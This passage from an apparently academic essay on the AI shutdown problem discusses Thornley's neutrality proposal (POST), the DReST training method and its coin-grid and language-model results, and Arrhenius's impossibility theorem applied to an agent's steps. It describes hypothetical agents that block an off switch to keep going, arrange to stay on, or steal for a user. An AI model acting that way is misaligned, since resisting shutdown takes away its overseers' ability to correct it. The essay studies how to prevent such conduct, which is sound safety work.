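Thornley calls this property neutrality. It rules out sadistic choices whenever both trajectories could stop at the same points, because the trajectory with good steps has the higher total at each of those points. With some further assumptions, he shows that the agent adds up the value of each option at every possible length and ignores how likely each length is. A critical level then makes no difference, since it subtracts the same amount from both options at any given length.

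Ignoring these probabilities can make an agent reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If nobody shuts it down, it will earn another $100 later. The chance of shutdown is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals, so working earns about $100 on average and stealing about $3. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that the agent would at least allow people to shut it down and retrain it to avoid illegal acts. They could do so only after the theft, so the reply works best where early mistakes do little harm.

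Neutral agents may also try to arrange in advance to stay on if they get good news and to shut down if they get bad news. Thornley accepts that neutrality can favour such arrangements, but expects them to have large enough drawbacks that agents will seldom make them.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* raises a different objection, which is that longer runs are often worth having. In its example, an agent can collect more coins by pressing a button that extends the game. An ordinary agent presses it, but an agent trained to be neutral does so only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring, so there is no limit to how many it might miss. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, though, because an agent that reliably takes the longer run for its greater value has the same preference that would lead it to block an off switch.

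### Training an agent to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train agents to satisfy POST. Their method, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), has an agent repeat the same task many times and pays it less for lengths it has already chosen often. On the i-th run, the reward for collecting a coin worth v is

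λ^(N − (i − 1)/K) × v/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how many earlier runs had the same length, K is how many lengths are possible, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the first three runs were all long. On the fourth run, the agent's reward is multiplied by 0.85 if it chooses the long run again and by 1.17 if it chooses the short one.

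The agent can't tell one run from another, so it can't alternate on purpose. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy chooses the length at random and then collects as much as it can in the time available.

They trained agents to collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button delayed the end of the run. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coin value that an agent collected, given the run length it had chosen. They measured neutrality as how unpredictable that choice of length was. In their main grid, agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.94 for usefulness and 0.20 for neutrality. Agents trained with DReST scored 0.90 and 0.99, and their training took about as long.

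More recent work applies DReST to deep reinforcement learning and to four language models, including Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. According to a 7 October 2026 update to *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, the order of the options partly caused some earlier language-model results. The researchers repeated those experiments with larger models, shuffled the options and let the models reason before answering. They report that both kinds of agent stayed neutral and useful in situations they had not met in training. On the test set, the reinforcement-learning agents were 11% or 17% more useful than agents with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm.

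The grids of Thornley and colleagues contained coins but nothing harmful, and their measure of usefulness would not penalise the robot's crash because it compares each run with the best available run of the same length. If crashing is the only way to finish in 11 steps, 70 is the best possible 11-step total, and a robot that crashes gets the maximum score. A robot could be perfectly useful and perfectly neutral by this measure and still crash a third of the time.

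### A range of critical levels

A less sweeping kind of incompleteness would still keep the robot from crashing when it could stop instead. Thornley's paper on critical levels discusses views that use a range of levels and rank one population above another only if it scores higher at every level in the range. With a range from 0 to 2, stopping ranks above the crash, because it scores 80 to the crash's 70 at a level of 0 and 60 to 48 at a level of 2. The crash and the tidying are unranked, because the tidying scores higher at 0 and the crash scores higher at 2. These views never give a sadistic verdict, because the good ending always scores higher at a level of 0.

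Thornley objects that neutral lives can then offset good ones. Suppose the robot could make one more delivery at +8, followed by five neutral steps. Continuing would add 8 to its score at a level of 0 and subtract 4 at a level of 2, so it would be neither better nor worse than stopping, even though the extra steps contain something good and nothing bad. The range doesn't solve the shutdown problem either. Three more deliveries at +8 would raise the score at every level in the range, so the robot would still have a reason to block the switch.

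### A free stop and a ban on harmful exits

A designer could also keep averaging or a critical level and deal with the bad endings directly, by guaranteeing a free stop or forbidding harmful exits. The table shows what a robot following one of those rules would do in the cases where it chose the wrong ending.

| Case | With a free stop | With a ban on harmful exits |
|---|---|---|
| It can only crash or tidy | Stops | Tidies |
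| Docking takes three steps (averaging) | Stops | Docks |
| Damage would make the staff switch it off | Stops | Tidies, if the ban covers the damage |
| It quits before further good steps | Still quits | Still quits |
| It prolongs a bad run (averaging) | Still limps on | Still limps on |
| It blocks the switch to keep going | Still blocks it | Still blocks it |

Both repairs can keep the robot from doing harm to end the episode. Neither is meant for a robot that quits too early or has an incentive to keep going. The robot still tidies under the ban, unlike under the free stop, but the ban is much harder to write.

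A rule could forbid any ending made up only of bad steps when one made up only of good steps is available. The ban would not apply to a mixed ending, such as one where the robot crashes, does one tidying job and then finishes. That ending would score 5.92 under averaging and 47 under the critical-level rule, so both would still rank it above twenty jobs, which score 3.33 and 40. Forbidding every bad step would rule out the mixed ending, but it would also prevent the robot from ever blocking an aisle for one step at −1 to make twenty deliveries.

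A more moderate ban would add up the steps of each ending, leaving out the opening, and forbid any ending with a sum below zero when another has a sum of zero or more. This rules out the crash at −10 and the crash followed by one job at −9, but allows the blocked aisle. When the jammed robot has a free stop, it also rules out limping to the charger, at −20. The ban would still let an averaging robot choose to crash and then do eleven jobs, for an average of 3.68, over doing all twenty jobs without a crash. It also relies on the total rule, and a designer who trusts totals that far needs some further reason, such as scarce time, to rank the remaining endings by anything else.

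### Arrhenius's six conditions

Arrhenius's theorem implies that no cleverer formula will escape every cost of this kind, provided that it ranks all possible populations by welfare alone. Translated from people to steps, his six conditions are:

- Dominance: if two trajectories have the same number of steps, and every step of one is better than every step of the other, the first is better.
- Addition: if adding some steps that are worse than the existing ones makes a trajectory worse, then adding a greater number of steps that are worse still is at least as bad.
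- Minimal non-extreme priority: for some number n, adding n excellent steps and one slightly bad step is at least as good as adding n + 1 barely good steps.
- No repugnant conclusion: some run of equally excellent steps is at least as good as any run of barely good ones.
- No anti-egalitarian conclusion: a trajectory of equally good steps is at least as good as one with the same number of unequal steps and a lower positive average.
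- No sadistic conclusion: adding only bad steps is never better than adding only good ones.

The proof builds a loop of five trajectories, using four barely good levels of which level 4 is the highest.

1. Start with a long run in which every step is at level 2.
2. It is at least as good as an equally long trajectory that has some excellent steps, has all its other steps at level 1, and averages less than level 2. Otherwise the anti-egalitarian conclusion would hold.
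3. That is at least as good as the same excellent steps followed by one slightly bad step. Otherwise the sadistic conclusion would hold.
4. That is at least as good as a trajectory in which a few steps at level 4 replace the bad step and some of the excellent ones, by minimal non-extreme priority.
5. That is at least as good as keeping the remaining excellent steps and replacing those at level 4 with a greater number at level 3, enough to match the length of the first trajectory.

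The last link, that the fourth trajectory is at least as good as the fifth, is the hardest to prove. If the remaining excellent steps are good enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, they are at least as good alone as any run at level 4. A run at level 4 that is as long as the fifth trajectory is at least as good as that trajectory, because its steps are all equally good and its average is higher. So adding the steps at level 3 can't improve on the excellent steps alone. If the fourth trajectory were worse than the fifth, it would also be worse than the excellent steps alone, so adding its few steps at level 4 would make things worse. By the addition condition, adding the more numerous steps at level 3 would then be at least as bad, which contradicts the assumption that the fifth trajectory is better.

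The first trajectory must therefore be at least as good as the fifth. But they have the same number of steps, and every step of the fifth is better, so by dominance the fifth is better than the first.

Dominance is as hard to deny for steps as for people. Velleman's examples don't count against it, because they compare lives with equally good moments in a different order. Addition is slightly easier to deny, since someone who judges a life as a story could think that a long dull ending does less harm than a short one.

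Minimal non-extreme priority is more compelling for one agent's steps than for different people's lives. A person with a slightly bad life gets nothing from the excellent lives of others, but an agent with welfare of its own would have both the slightly bad step and the excellent ones. A ban on every bad step violates this condition, as does Arrhenius's own example, the maximin rule, which judges a population by its worst-off member.

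The case against the anti-egalitarian conclusion assumes both that equality is better and that a higher total is better. Only the assumption about totals applies to the steps of a single agent. That assumption is enough to make Sider's theory unattractive for a robot whose steps are benefits to customers, but the theory is more defensible as an account of one agent's welfare.

Avoiding the repugnant conclusion is the easiest condition for a designer to relax. Eighty-one small favours may be worth more than ten large ones if each helps somebody. A time limit, which has no counterpart for populations, can also prevent the problem, because the proof needs enough barely good steps to outweigh the excellent ones. If barely good steps are worth at most 0.1, excellent ones at least 8, and no episode exceeds 330 steps, the total rule satisfies all six conditions.

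As argued earlier, the requirement that a rule avoid the sadistic conclusion is compelling when the values represent harm or welfare, but not when they are only a training signal.

The theorem also assumes completeness, so a rule that leaves some trajectories unranked can escape it. Arrhenius doubts that this escape works for populations. He asks what reason a theory based only on welfare could have for calling two populations incomparable, and mentions another of his theorems that doesn't assume completeness. POST doesn't need such a reason, because it is a proposal about how an agent should choose, not about which trajectories are better. A designer can believe that tidying is better than crashing and still train the robot to have no preference between them, so that it leaves the off switch alone. But if the robot knows the lengths in advance, the designer must also give it a harmless way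 to finish at every length at which it could do harm.
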